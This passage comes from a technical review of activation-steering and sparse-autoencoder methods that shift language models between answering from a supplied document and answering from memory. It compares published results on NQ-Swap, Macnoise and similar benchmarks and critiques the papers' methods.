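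Building the vector takes little data. One built from 1,500 ConFiQA examples took about 13 minutes to compute and pointed in almost the same direction as one built from 13,500 (cosine similarity 0.9999). Although these vectors were built from ConFiQA, they did worse on it than the vector built from NQ-Swap. With them, the model gave the document's answer to about 55 percent of single-fact questions, compared with 71 percent with the NQ-Swap vector.

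### One direction for both sources

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, use a single vector to move the model toward either source. Their prompts contain no instruction, just the question, either alone or after a false sentence such as "The capital of France is Lyon." To compute the vector, they keep only questions that the model answers correctly in five phrasings without the false sentence, and answers with the false alternative when the sentence is present. This ensures that the model knows the fact and has used the sentence.

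They choose the layer without testing any answers. At each layer, they average the last-token states for the two kinds of prompt, $\bar x_{q}$ and $\bar x_{c,q}$, and measure the angle between the averages. They pick the layer where the angle is largest, leaving out the final layer because its states mainly reflect the word about to be printed:

$$\ell = \arg\min_l\, \cos\big(\bar x_{q}^{(l)},\, \bar x_{c,q}^{(l)}\big), \qquad v = \bar x_{q}^{(\ell)} - \bar x_{c,q}^{(\ell)}$$

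A positive strength moves the model toward its memory, and a negative one toward the document. The vector is the passage-only vector of Anand and colleagues with its sign reversed, apart from the choice of examples and layer. Lou and colleagues add it once, at the last token of the prompt. The table gives results on NQ-Swap, in percent, and counts only replies that contain exactly one of the two answers.

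| Model | Layer | Memory answers, steered toward memory | Document answers, steered toward the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 33.7 → 56.8 | 49.4 → 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 46.5 → 54.6 | 36.7 → 56.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 32.8 → 80.9 | 52.6 → 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 42.2 → 59.0 | 45.8 → 60.2 |

A control vector from a random split of the data left these rates almost unchanged. With eight times as much evidence for the false answer, Llama's rate of answering from memory fell to 17.1 percent without steering, but steering still raised it to 47.9 percent.

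As the strength changes, the two rates move smoothly in opposite directions, but single replies often pass through a mixed stage. When asked when the first Ninja Turtles came out, Llama first answers "1999", as the passage says. At a higher strength it says the first comic was published in "1984, not 1999", and at a still higher strength it says just "1984". The middle reply is arguably the most useful, since it mentions the disagreement. Other mixed replies are nonsense, such as one that says the *Titanic* sank "in Saint Petersburg in the North Atlantic Ocean". Some answers never change, such as Llama's answer that the George V Coast is in Africa, which it takes from the passage and still gives at strength 3, although it answers Antarctica without the passage.

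#### Transfer to other conflicts

The researchers then applied the NQ-Swap vector to other datasets without recomputing it or retuning its strength. On ParaConflict, which has short and long passages asserting false facts, steering toward memory raised Llama's memory answers from 15.8 to 83.9 percent, and steering toward the document raised its document answers from 81.4 to 90.8 percent. On CounterFact, which has false statements about topics such as citizenship and religion, the gains were only 3.2 and 0.7 points, respectively. Gemma's gains on CounterFact were 28.8 and 25.2 points, so how well a vector transfers depends on both the model and the dataset.

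A test of nearby strengths shows that these rates can leave out damaged output. In that test, Lou and colleagues count only replies they class as valid, and the number of valid replies drops as the strength rises. On Macnoise, memory answers rise from 46.7 to 72.4 percent of valid replies at the chosen strength, but valid replies fall from 1,047 to 749. If the missing replies count as failures, the steered rate is about 52 percent. On MemoTrap, the proverb test, the rate rises from 67.0 to 85.6 percent of valid replies, but with the same correction it falls slightly, to about 64 percent.

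#### Transfer to retrieval, conversation and rules

The document direction also helped on tasks without a deliberate conflict, though usually not by much.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| RGB, false retrieved passages | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 |
| CRAG, ordinary web results | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 |
| LoCoMo, long conversations | 8.5 → 13.2 | 9.8 → 13.1 |
| LoCoMo-Plus, links between distant turns | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 |
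| LongMemEval, chat histories | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 |
| IFEval, explicit rules | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 |
| FollowBench, explicit rules | 14.5 → 14.9 | 15.7 → 18.3 |

Gains are most consistently large on RGB, but its scoring counts the false answer in the passages as correct. One of the "corrected" replies names Donald Trump as the winner of the 2020 US presidential election. CRAG is closer to ordinary retrieval, and the four models gained between 1.1 and 2.5 points on it. The tasks other than RGB each used about 400 to 500 items, so a score near 25 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, and many of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

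The published examples list positive strengths for replies that moved toward the document, but the paper defines positive strengths as favouring memory. The researchers presumably reversed the sign for these tasks. If they did not, the examples would contradict their explanation of the gains.

### A learned direction with a stated intent

The vectors above come mainly from comparing prompts with and without a passage. Minder, Du and colleagues kept the passage in both prompts and changed only the instruction in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024). For example, the passage says that the capital of France is London, and the instruction is either "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context". Their measure, pair accuracy, counts the model as correct only if it answers Paris in the first case and London in the second. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B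 on 2,048 examples of this task so they could study a model that did it well.

To find where the model selects a source, they used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. They saved the attention heads' outputs at the last token under one instruction and inserted them into a run with the other instruction. Copying the outputs from layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the answer in either direction, but the document answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. This suggests that the middle layers record which source to use, and later layers bring in the answer from that source.

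The researchers next searched layer 16 for a single direction that carried the decision. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1, $x_t$ the hidden state in the current run and $x_s$ the state in a run with the opposite instruction. The patched state keeps everything in $x_t$ except its component along $u$, which comes from $x_s$:

$$\tilde x_t = (I - uu^{\top})\,x_t + uu^{\top}x_s$$

Training adjusts only $u$ and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It minimises the average of $-\log p(a_s)$, where $a_s$ is the answer that the opposite instruction calls for and $p(a_s)$ is its probability in the patched run. The aim is to find the one component whose exchange does most to make the model answer as if the instruction had changed.

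After training, the second run is unnecessary, because the component can be set to a fixed number $c$:

$$\tilde x = (I - uu^{\top})\,x + c\,u$$

The researchers used $c = 6$ to steer towards the document and $c = -6$ to steer towards memory. Their method overwrites the component, so it does not change a state that already has the right value. Difference-of-means steering instead shifts every hidden state by the same amount, even one that already favours the intended source.

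Setting this component with no instruction in the prompt gave the fine-tuned model a pair accuracy of 83 percent, compared with 95 percent with the instruction. The same $u$ also worked in related models. The instruction-tuned Llama, which was not trained on the task, reached 73 percent, well above its score with written instructions. The base model beat its baseline with ten examples in the prompt but scored 0 percent without them.

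This transfer is limited to one model family. Minder and colleagues repeated the whole procedure to find directions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and those directions also worked in other versions of the same model. The Llama direction cannot be used directly in Gemma because Gemma's hidden states have different coordinates.

### What the direction represents

A steering vector that makes a model answer from the document more often may encode a choice between the document and the model's memory. It may also encode something broader, such as whether the prompt contains a passage at all, or a general tendency to follow instructions.

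Lou and colleagues tested the second possibility by building two more vectors, one from passages that agree with the model's memory and one from irrelevant passages. The three vectors are 26 to 29 degrees apart, which is very close in a space of thousands of dimensions. The table gives the average change across four datasets, calculated from their results for each.

| Passages used to build the vector | Memory answers, steered toward memory | Document answers, steered toward the document |
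|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | +33 points | +16 points |
| Agreeing | +23 points | +6 points |
| Irrelevant | +24 points | +5 points |

When the aim is to make the model answer from memory, a vector built from irrelevant passages achieves about 70 percent of the effect. Most of that effect therefore comes from moving the model's state closer to what it would be with no passage in the prompt. When the aim is to make the model follow the document, vectors built from conflicting passages work about three times as well as the others, which is better evidence for a direction specific to choosing between sources. The rates behind these averages closely match the rates that count only valid replies, so they may share that weakness.

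Obedience to instructions also seems to play a part. The instruction-only vector of Anand and colleagues still gained 8.5 points, although both prompts used to derive it contain the passage. On MemoTrap, whose prompts contain an instruction but no document, the document direction of Lou and colleagues raised Llama's compliance from 30.0 to 53.3 percent. However, the small gains on IFEval and FollowBench suggest that the vector does not broadly increase obedience. Minder and colleagues leave the effect of their direction on other kinds of instruction to future work.

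A direction can also distinguish between two supplied documents. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters two documents with incompatible answers. They computed a difference-of-means direction from the replies that followed each document, and it identified the chosen document almost perfectly on new questions, even when the documents swapped places. Without steering, the model followed the second document in 51.5 percent of cases. Steering raised this to 74.7 percent at strength 3 and lowered it to 32.2 percent at −3, while a random direction had almost no effect. One document in each pair contains the benchmark's original answer, so the direction may partly separate original text from altered text. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, steering changed the chosen document in only 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random vector.

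The same study found that choosing a source and telling the user about the conflict are separate inside the model. Even when the prompt asked the Qwen model to describe any disagreement, only 35.3 percent of replies did so. The direction for disclosure was clearest at a later layer, before the answer began. Of 109 replies that had not disclosed the conflict when asked, steering along this direction made 29 mention it, and adding a second direction against one-sided answers raised the number to 46. A vector that changes which document the model follows therefore will not reliably make it mention the other one.

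#### Whether the document erases the memory

If a passage erased the memory answer from the hidden state, a steering vector added later could not restore it. In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) measured how the hidden state changed in three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They used exam questions that each model answered correctly until a false statement in the prompt made it switch to the wrong answer. They computed the change in the last hidden state, $\Delta = x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{base}}$, and its angle $\theta$ to $w$, the unembedding vector that scores the correct token.

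The cosine of this angle averaged −0.115 in Qwen-3-4B, −0.060 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.146 in GLM-4-9B. A cosine of −1 would mean that the false statement moved the hidden state directly away from the correct answer, and 0 would mean that it moved the state at a right angle to that direction. The hidden states also changed little in magnitude. Zhang and Lin conclude that the model bypasses its knowledge without erasing it and only simulates accepting the new claim.

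The measurements support this less firmly than the title suggests. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two vectors are nearly at right angles, with a typical chance cosine of about ±0.02. The measured values are small but clearly more negative than that. The paper's own approximation for the change in the correct token's score, when $\Delta$ is at right angles to $x_{\text{base}}$, is

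$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert \cos\theta}{\lVert x_{\text{base}} \rVert}$$

By this formula, a purely sideways push would not lower the score, so the drop depends on the small negative part. The data fit this, since the cosine accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in how much the score drops in Qwen and GLM. Zhang and Lin did not steer the models. The steering results are better evidence than theirs that memory survives, because adding a vector at one layer often restores the right answer while the false passage is still in the prompt.

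#### Limits of a fixed average direction

A single fixed vector may fit some prompts poorly. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that the direction separating true statements from false ones inside a model rotates when the prompt contains a passage. In later layers, it rotates further if the passage contradicts the model's memory.

Difference-of-means steering can also fail where a learned direction works. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) used a related task in which Qwen2.5-3B had to choose between values that held in different contexts. The difference-of-means vector did no better than random vectors of the same length, but a trained four-dimensional subspace gave full control. In one setting, three random vectors changed between 2 and 57 percent of the answers, so comparing against only one random vector can make steering look more or less effective than it is.

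### What steering costs when there is no conflict

Lou and colleagues measured how much steering hurts performance when there is no conflict, using questions that Llama answered correctly without a conflicting passage. They kept the vector and steering strengths they had chosen for conflicts.

| Dataset | Unsteered | Steered toward memory | Steered toward the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 100% | 98.0% | 85.5% |
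| Macnoise | 100% | 80.8% | 86.7% |
| MemoTrap | 100% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| CounterFact | 100% | 88.8% | 91.7% |

The unsteered scores are 100 percent because of how the researchers selected the questions. Steering toward the document lowers them by 8 to 15 points. Steering toward memory lowers them even more on three of the four datasets, although the model has to answer these questions from memory. A likely reason is that the hidden state already resembles that of a prompt without a passage, so the vector pushes it beyond the states the model normally produces. An operator who left the vector on for every question would see this drop in accuracy whenever retrieval returned nothing that conflicted with memory.

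*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested several steering methods meant to increase context faithfulness, and every method significantly lowered accuracy in every model when the prompt contained distracting, irrelevant passages. The methods improved accuracy when a passage contained an updated fact, and left it about the same when there was no passage. Real search results often include irrelevant passages, but most conflict benchmarks supply a single, relevant passage.

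#### Disturbed attention

Steering may also make it harder for the model to find the right part of a document. An attention head compares a vector for the current token, called the query, with a vector for each earlier token, called a key. Tokens whose keys match the query best receive the most attention. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering that adds a vector $r$ to the query at strength $m$. Token $j$, with key $k_j$, then gains $m\, r\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ in its attention score, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Compared with another token $j'$, its score changes by

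$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}\; r \cdot (k_j - k_{j'})$$

Attention stays the same only if this difference is zero for every pair of tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80 percent of the attention, and steering often moved attention from these to less useful tokens. In one school mathematics problem, a steered model generated the false claim that the prompt did not give the price of a pizza.

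Their method, SKOP, collects the differences between the keys of important and unimportant tokens on ordinary tasks. It finds the main directions $U$ of these differences and removes them from the steering vector:

$$\tilde r = (I - UU^{\top})\,r$$

It does this only in the 20 percent of heads most likely to lose focus. Removing every direction along which keys vary would fully protect attention but also remove most of the steering effect, since steering the query works by redirecting attention.

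To test long prompts, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B to put its replies in quotation marks while it searched a text for an inserted fact. When the text was 1,000 tokens long, the model found the fact at least 99.5 percent of the time with or without query steering. At 16,000 tokens, it found the fact 97.8 percent of the time without steering, 72.6 percent with ordinary query steering and 88.2 percent with SKOP.

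These results do not directly measure the effect of ContextFocus. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik steered for other behaviours and at every layer, and they leave the analysis of vectors added to the hidden state for future work. Such a vector affects the keys and the feed-forward layers as well as the queries, so the formula above does not cover its whole effect. However, ConFiQA's passages are short, so ContextFocus's results there are only weak evidence about whether a steered model can still find one sentence in a long document.

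## Editing sparse-autoencoder features

A steering vector shifts the whole hidden state, including parts unrelated to choosing a source. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a more selective edit, because a researcher can raise or lower a few of their features and leave the rest unchanged.

### How an SAE rewrites a hidden state

Researchers train an SAE on the hidden states of one layer of a finished language model, whose own weights stay fixed. The SAE's encoder turns a hidden state $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat x$ from that list:

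$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_i z_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector with as many entries as the hidden state. The model learns $W$, $b$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and all the $f_i$ during training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature's activation is either zero or positive. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ while limiting how many features are active at once, either with a penalty or by keeping only the largest activations. For Llama3-8B, the hidden state has 4,096 entries and the SAE has 131,072 features, nearly all zero for any given token.

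A model represents far more concepts than its hidden state has numbers, so the concepts overlap, and changing one number affects several of them. Sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features are meant to overlap less. If one feature were active only when the model was about to copy from a passage, lowering it would reduce copying without changing what the hidden state encodes about France.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two common faults in SAE features. An SAE may split one concept among several features, or a narrow feature may take over part of a broader one. A concept can therefore be present in the hidden state even when a feature that represents it is at zero.

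### SpARE step by step

SpARE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, assumes that a small group of features together controls which source the model uses. Given a trained SAE, it works as follows:

1. Ask the model questions with false passages, and sort the examples into those where it gave the document answer and those where it gave the memory answer.
2. Encode the hidden state of each prompt's last token, and average the feature activations within each group.
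3. Measure how well each feature's activation predicts the model's choice, and keep the best predictors.
4. Assign each of these features to the group in which its average activation is higher. The list $z_{\text{doc}}$ holds the averages of the document features and zeros everywhere else, and $z_{\text{mem}}$ does the same for the memory features.
5. For a new question, encode the last token's hidden state and work out how much of each feature to remove and how much to add.
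6. Decode these amounts and add the result to the hidden state.

The measure in step 3 is the mutual information between a feature's activation $Z_i$ and the model's choice $Y$:

$$I(Z_i;Y)=\sum_{z,\,y} P(z,y)\,\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

A feature's score is zero if its activation carries no information about the choice. The program keeps the highest-scoring features that together account for a set share of the total score, 7 percent for Llama3-8B and 1 percent for Gemma-2-9B. For Gemma, this leaves about 400 features across six layers, or roughly 0.05 percent of the features in those layers.

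The amounts in step 5 depend on the current activations $z$:

$$z^- = \min(z,\; z_{\text{undesired}}), \qquad z^+ = \max(z_{\text{desired}} - z,\; 0)$$

With steering strength $m$, the new hidden state is then

$$x' = x + m\Big(\sum_i z_i^+ f_i - \sum_i z_i^- f_i\Big)$$

Suppose feature A is a document feature with an average activation of 4 in its group, and feature B is a memory feature with an average of 3. The lists are $z_{\text{doc}} = (4, 0)$ and $z_{\text{mem}} = (0, 3)$. On the Lyon prompt the activations are $(5, 1)$, and the operator wants the memory answer. SpARE removes $\min(5, 4) = 4$ from A and adds $\max(3 - 1, 0) = 2$ to B. At strength 1, the edit corresponds to activations of $(1, 3)$.

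On another prompt the activations might be $(0.5, 4)$, already close to those of an answer from memory. SpARE then removes 0.5 from A and adds nothing to B. A fixed steering vector would have changed this state by the same amount as the first state.

These limits hold exactly only at strength 1, and Zhao and colleagues used strengths between 1.8 and 3. At strength 2, the Lyon edit subtracts 8 from a feature whose activation is 5. This leaves −3, and the encoder never produces negative activations. At such strengths, the minimum and maximum still set the proportions of the edit but no longer cap its size.

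Both groups of examples contain a false passage, so the difference found in step 2 cannot come from the mere presence of a passage. That presence seems to explain much of the effect of the vector Lou and colleagues used to steer toward memory. SpARE compares the model's behavior on similar prompts, which is closer to the choice between sources.

The weighting formula published by Zhao and colleagues looks wrong. They weight the averages by the model's confidence in its answer, which they say helped slightly. Their formula divides the log-probability of the chosen answer by the sum of both answers' log-probabilities. Because log-probabilities are negative and close to zero for likely answers, this gives confident examples the least weight. An example where the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.05 gets a weight of 0.03, while one where the model is nearly undecided,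 at 0.5 and 0.4, gets 0.43. The code may use a different formula.

### Why the edit goes on top of the original state

A simpler method would change the activations, decode them, and replace the hidden state with the result. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell almost to zero because the SAE's reconstruction loses information that later layers need.

For example, let the hidden state be $(5, 1, 2)$, with feature A pointing along the first number and feature B along the second. No feature covers the third, so the reconstruction is $(5, 1, 0)$. Replacing the state after the strength-1 edit gives $(1, 3, 0)$, which loses the third number. Adding only the change, $(-4, +2, 0)$, to the original gives $(1, 3, 2)$. Lamsiyah and colleagues write the general rule, in slightly different symbols, as

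$$x' = x + \sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\, f_i = \hat x' + e, \qquad e = x - \hat x$$

where $z'$ holds the edited activations, $\hat x'$ is their reconstruction, and $e$ is the part of the hidden state that the SAE failed to rebuild. Keeping $e$ also makes experiments easier to interpret. If a researcher swaps in the reconstruction, any change in the answers could come from the edit or from the lost information. Even with $e$ in place, the edited state may be unlike any that the model produces on its own.

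### Results in both directions

Zhao and colleagues tested SpARE on NQ-Swap and Macnoise, putting three solved examples in each prompt. These examples had true passages, so they showed the answer format without indicating which source to prefer in a conflict. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the intended one, without and with steering.

| Model | NQ-Swap, document | NQ-Swap, memory | Macnoise, document | Macnoise, memory |
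|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 42.7 → 77.7 | 26.6 → 47.5 | 69.4 → 92.2 | 19.0 → 30.7 |
| Llama2-7B | 41.7 → 69.3 | 22.2 → 43.8 | 62.4 → 87.3 | 22.4 → 35.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46.0 → 73.8 | 26.3 → 44.1 | 59.3 → 88.0 | 17.1 → 35.5 |

SpARE gained 23 to 35 points when steering toward the document but only 12 to 22 when steering toward memory, and every model gave the memory answer to fewer than half of the questions. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a general preference for the supplied text. Another possible cause is that the models did not know the answers to some of the test questions. Zhao and colleagues describe checking for this knowledge only on the questions they used as examples in the prompt.

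Steering also made the results less dependent on the examples in the prompt. Across five random sets of examples, the share of NQ-Swap questions that Llama3-8B answered from the document had a standard deviation of 8.4 points without steering and 1.2 points with it.

#### Which layers work

Editing one layer at a time had the most effect in the middle of the network, where a simple classifier also best detected conflicts from the hidden state. For the main results, Zhao and colleagues edited layers 13 to 16 of Llama3-8B, 12 to 15 of Llama2-7B, and 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 of Gemma-2-9B. *REAL* (2025) ranked Llama3-8B's layers by a different method and applied SpARE-style edits to the best ones. These included layers 13 to 16 but also 5, 11 and 12, so useful layers may begin earlier than SpARE's choice suggests.

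In Llama3-8B, an edit at layer 15 that steered the model toward the document concentrated the hidden state in fewer, larger values from layer 19 on, while an edit that steered it toward memory spread the hidden state more evenly. The same difference appears without steering between runs in which the model follows the document and runs in which it follows memory. This suggests that the edit reproduces at least part of the model's ordinary behaviour, though Zhao and colleagues do not explain the cause.

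#### What happens without each part

Zhao and colleagues also tested the method with parts left out. Removing the undesired features without adding the desired ones reduced accuracy to zero in both directions. Adding the desired features without removing the undesired ones gave worse results than no steering. Applying the full lists $z_{\text{doc}}$ and $z_{\text{mem}}$ to every question, without adjusting for the current activations, gave results close to the unsteered ones.

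They take the zero as a sign that SpARE removes the features behind the original behaviour. But a model that gives neither answer may instead have a damaged hidden state, and at a strength of about 2 the subtraction often overshoots. A control that removed equally large but unrelated features would help distinguish these explanations.

Later work casts doubt on the other two findings. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, picked features by SpARE's rule but, according to their formulas, added one fixed vector at a single layer. This raised the share of NQ-Swap questions on which Llama2-7B gave the document answer from 38.1 to 69.7 percent, almost the same as the 69.3 percent SpARE achieved by adjusting its edit to each question. A method by Zhang and colleagues, described below, shows that adding features without removing any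 can also work. SpARE's full procedure may be necessary for its own large feature set and settings, but SAE steering in general does not seem to depend on it.

### Other ways to choose the features

Steering Target Atoms (STA) is a simpler alternative that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, developed to make replies safer. They ran a model on questions followed by a good or a bad answer and compared two quantities for each feature: its average activation and how often it was active at all. STA keeps a feature only if both are sufficiently higher for the good answers. With $\Delta a_j$ the difference in average activation and $\Delta r_j$ the difference in frequency, the steering vector is

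$$v = \sum_{j\,\in\, S} \Delta a_j\, f_j, \qquad S = \{\,j : \Delta a_j \ge \tau_a \text{ and } \Delta r_j \ge \tau_r\,\}$$

where $\tau_a$ and $\tau_r$ are thresholds. The published formula also adds the decoder's constant $b$, which has nothing to do with the behaviour. In SpARE this constant cancels, because the method subtracts one decoded list from another.

In the original tests, STA raised the average safety score of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B from 83.9 to 97.6 percent, while its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.7 to 71.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues later applied STA to knowledge conflicts. STA produced the document answer for 24 to 61 percent of the NQ-Swap questions that the models had originally answered from memory, and SpARE did so for 49 to 70 percent. Both methods edited the same layers, so the difference comes from how they choose features and apply the edit.

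Every such ranking assumes that a higher-scoring feature steers better. Liu and colleagues tested this by using between 100 and 1,500 of the top features. As they added features, success usually rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, so many of the added features had no effect or made steering worse. They also kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the actual top 100.

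They attribute this to feature splitting. If the SAE has split one concept across several features, some of those features may score low even though their directions are similar to that of a high-scoring one. Their method adds close neighbours of the top features, weighted by similarity. With SpARE's ranking, it raised the document-answer rate on NQ-Swap from 69.7 to 71.3 percent in Llama2-7B, from 59.8 to 60.1 percent in Gemma2-2B and from 61.3 to 62.9 percent in Gemma3-12B. The rates for the two smaller models varied by 1 to 3 points between random seeds, so the gain is small at best.

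The chosen features can also be hard to interpret. When Liu and colleagues looked for features that reduce toxic language, the top-ranked one had the published description "references to creativity and personal expression related to arts and design". The fourth, described as strong frustration or anger, made more sense. Scoring can identify a feature that correlates with a behaviour without explaining why it does.

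### Single features

Steering a single feature is sometimes enough to make a model answer from a supplied document instead of its memory. In *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-3.1-8B for features that were active more often in answers from the document than in answers from memory, or the reverse. They then added one feature's direction at a time, tuning the strength for each. Many single features turned memory answers into document answers in nearly 100 percent of cases, while random features did much worse.

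The test is easy to pass, however, because it counts a reply as following the document if enough of the reply's words appear there, even if the document is irrelevant. For example, one question is which company used the island of Saint Helena as an important port. The correct answer, which the model has memorized, is the East India Company, but the passage only mentions a Royal Mail Ship that sailed to the island. If steering makes the model answer "Royal Mail Ship", the test counts that as a success.

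The features worked through retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy text from the prompt. They also worked in the instruction-tuned version of the model and with longer contexts. When Xin and colleagues changed the wording of the prompt, only features from early layers still had the expected effect. Features from later layers seem more closely tied to a particular task or particular words, so an operator who edits the prompt would need to retest those features.

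### Key Path Identification

Zhang and colleagues found similarly strong single features in Gemma-2-9B and built a method on them. They steered separately with each document feature that SpARE's ranking selects in layers 30 and 31. Most had little effect, but a few each corrected more answers alone than SpARE did with the whole set. The most useful feature in layer 30 had a fairly low rank, so a method that selects features from the top of the ranking must include many weak ones to reach it.

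A feature may rank high only because a stronger one tends to switch it on. Key Path Identification (KPI) tries to tell the two apart by recording which features activate which:

1. For each layer in a wide range (18 to 36 in Gemma-2-9B), take the ten highest-ranked document features as candidates.
2. Steer with one candidate at a time on ten example questions. In the same layer and every later one, note the five features whose activations rise the most.
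3. Draw an arrow from the steered candidate to each of those features that is itself a candidate.
4. Rank the candidates by the number of arrows pointing to them.
5. Steer with each top-ranked candidate alone on 200 questions. The layer containing the most effective one is the key layer.
6. Keep the top-ranked candidates in the key layer and in the layers before it.

The strength of the link from feature $u$ to feature $v$ is the average rise in activation over the $n$ example questions:

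$$\bar\Delta_{u\to v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(a_v^{(u)}(k) - a_v(k)\big)$$

where $a_v(k)$ is the normal activation of $v$ on question $k$, and $a_v^{(u)}(k)$ is its activation while the program steers with $u$. If features in layers 24, 25 and 26 all raise the same feature in layer 28, that feature receives three arrows. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the group's effect passes through it. Later layers collect more arrows anyway, because more features come before them, and this is why step 5 tests the candidates directly. Building the graph for Gemma-2-9B took 3.9 hours on one graphics card.

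For Gemma-2-9B, the key layer is 28. KPI keeps eight features for Macnoise and 11 for NQ-Swap, all from layers 23 to 28. It adds their directions at the last token of the prompt, each multiplied by 0.9 times the feature's largest recorded activation, and does not remove any. Within one layer, the sum of these directions is a fixed steering vector, so KPI uses the SAE to help find a good one.

The next table shows how often each method produced the document answer, in percent, on examples that the unsteered model had answered from memory.

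| Model | NQ-Swap, SpARE | NQ-Swap, KPI | Macnoise, SpARE | Macnoise, KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.8 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 | 50.7 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.5 | 79.3 | 43.0 | 75.8 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18 percent over SpARE, or about 10 percentage points. More than half of that comes from Gemma-2-9B on Macnoise, and the other five gains average 5.6 points.

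Gemma's gains may not come mainly from using fewer features. SpARE edits layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 of this model, so it skips the key layer and the two layers before it. Six of the 11 features that KPI uses on NQ-Swap also appear in SpARE's published list for Gemma, and the other five come from layers 26 and 28. Zhang and colleagues attribute SpARE's low score on Macnoise to its choice of layers. Isolating the effect of dropping weak features would require running both methods on the same layers.

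#### Costs without a conflict

Zhao and colleagues had found that SpARE mostly preserved an answer when they steered toward the source the model would have used anyway. Zhang and colleagues instead steered toward the document on questions where the passage was unaltered and the model already answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of answers that remained correct.

| Model and dataset | Unsteered | SpARE | KPI |
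|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 99.8 | 88.2 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 99.0 | 84.5 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, NQ-Swap | 100.0 | 76.8 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, Macnoise | 99.3 | 82.8 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Macnoise | 100.0 | 82.0 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Macnoise | 99.5 | 95.3 | 95.5 |

On questions where the document and the model's memory did not conflict, SpARE lost between 4 and 23 points and KPI between 1 and 5. This smaller loss is better evidence for KPI than its modest gains on conflicts, because an operator usually cannot tell in advance which questions involve a conflict. SpARE would spoil up to a quarter of the answers to questions without one.

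SpARE's edit also transferred badly to FaithEval, whose passages contain longer arguments for their false claims. Unsteered Llama-3.1-8B gave the document's answer 48.0 percent of the time. With the features and strengths chosen on NQ-Swap, SpARE lowered this to 13.1 percent and KPI raised it to 60.9 percent.

On tasks without a document, the damage depended on how many tokens were edited. Neither method noticeably changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when it edited only the last token of the prompt. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on school mathematics, which requires a longer reply, fell from 62.6 to 55.4 percent with SpARE's NQ-Swap settings and to 61.6 percent with KPI's. When Zhang and colleagues edited every token, SpARE reduced Gemma's MMLU score from 69.6 to 23.0 percent, and the model produced fragments of web addresses. KPI reduced the score to 60.1 or 67.1 percent, depending on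 the dataset used to choose the features.

#### Attention on the answer

To see how the features act, Zhang and colleagues measured how much Gemma's heads attended to the answer's tokens in the passage, such as "Lyon" in a passage that names Lyon as the capital. Steering with a key feature in layer 28 increased attention to the answer in most heads of the next important layer. Another layer-28 feature, with fairly high mutual information but little steering effect, produced smaller increases and more decreases.

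A strong feature in layer 24 lowered attention to the answer in many heads in layer 25, but raised it in most heads by the next key layer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such early features affect attention indirectly, by switching on later features that direct it. This may explain why KPI's full set of features corrected more of Gemma's answers than any single feature did.

The key feature in layer 28 has close counterparts in neighbouring layers, with similar directions and effects. The layer 28 direction still worked when the researchers added it a few layers earlier. They estimate that the pattern forms and acts mainly between layers 26 and 29.

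A successful edit does not prove that the model normally decides this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an earlier case in which an edit combined a part of the hidden state that merely correlated with a concept with a normally dormant part that could affect the output. The edit changed the answer through a mechanism the model did not otherwise use. The attention measurements make KPI's account more plausible, but they also come from steered runs.

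### Where these methods can be used

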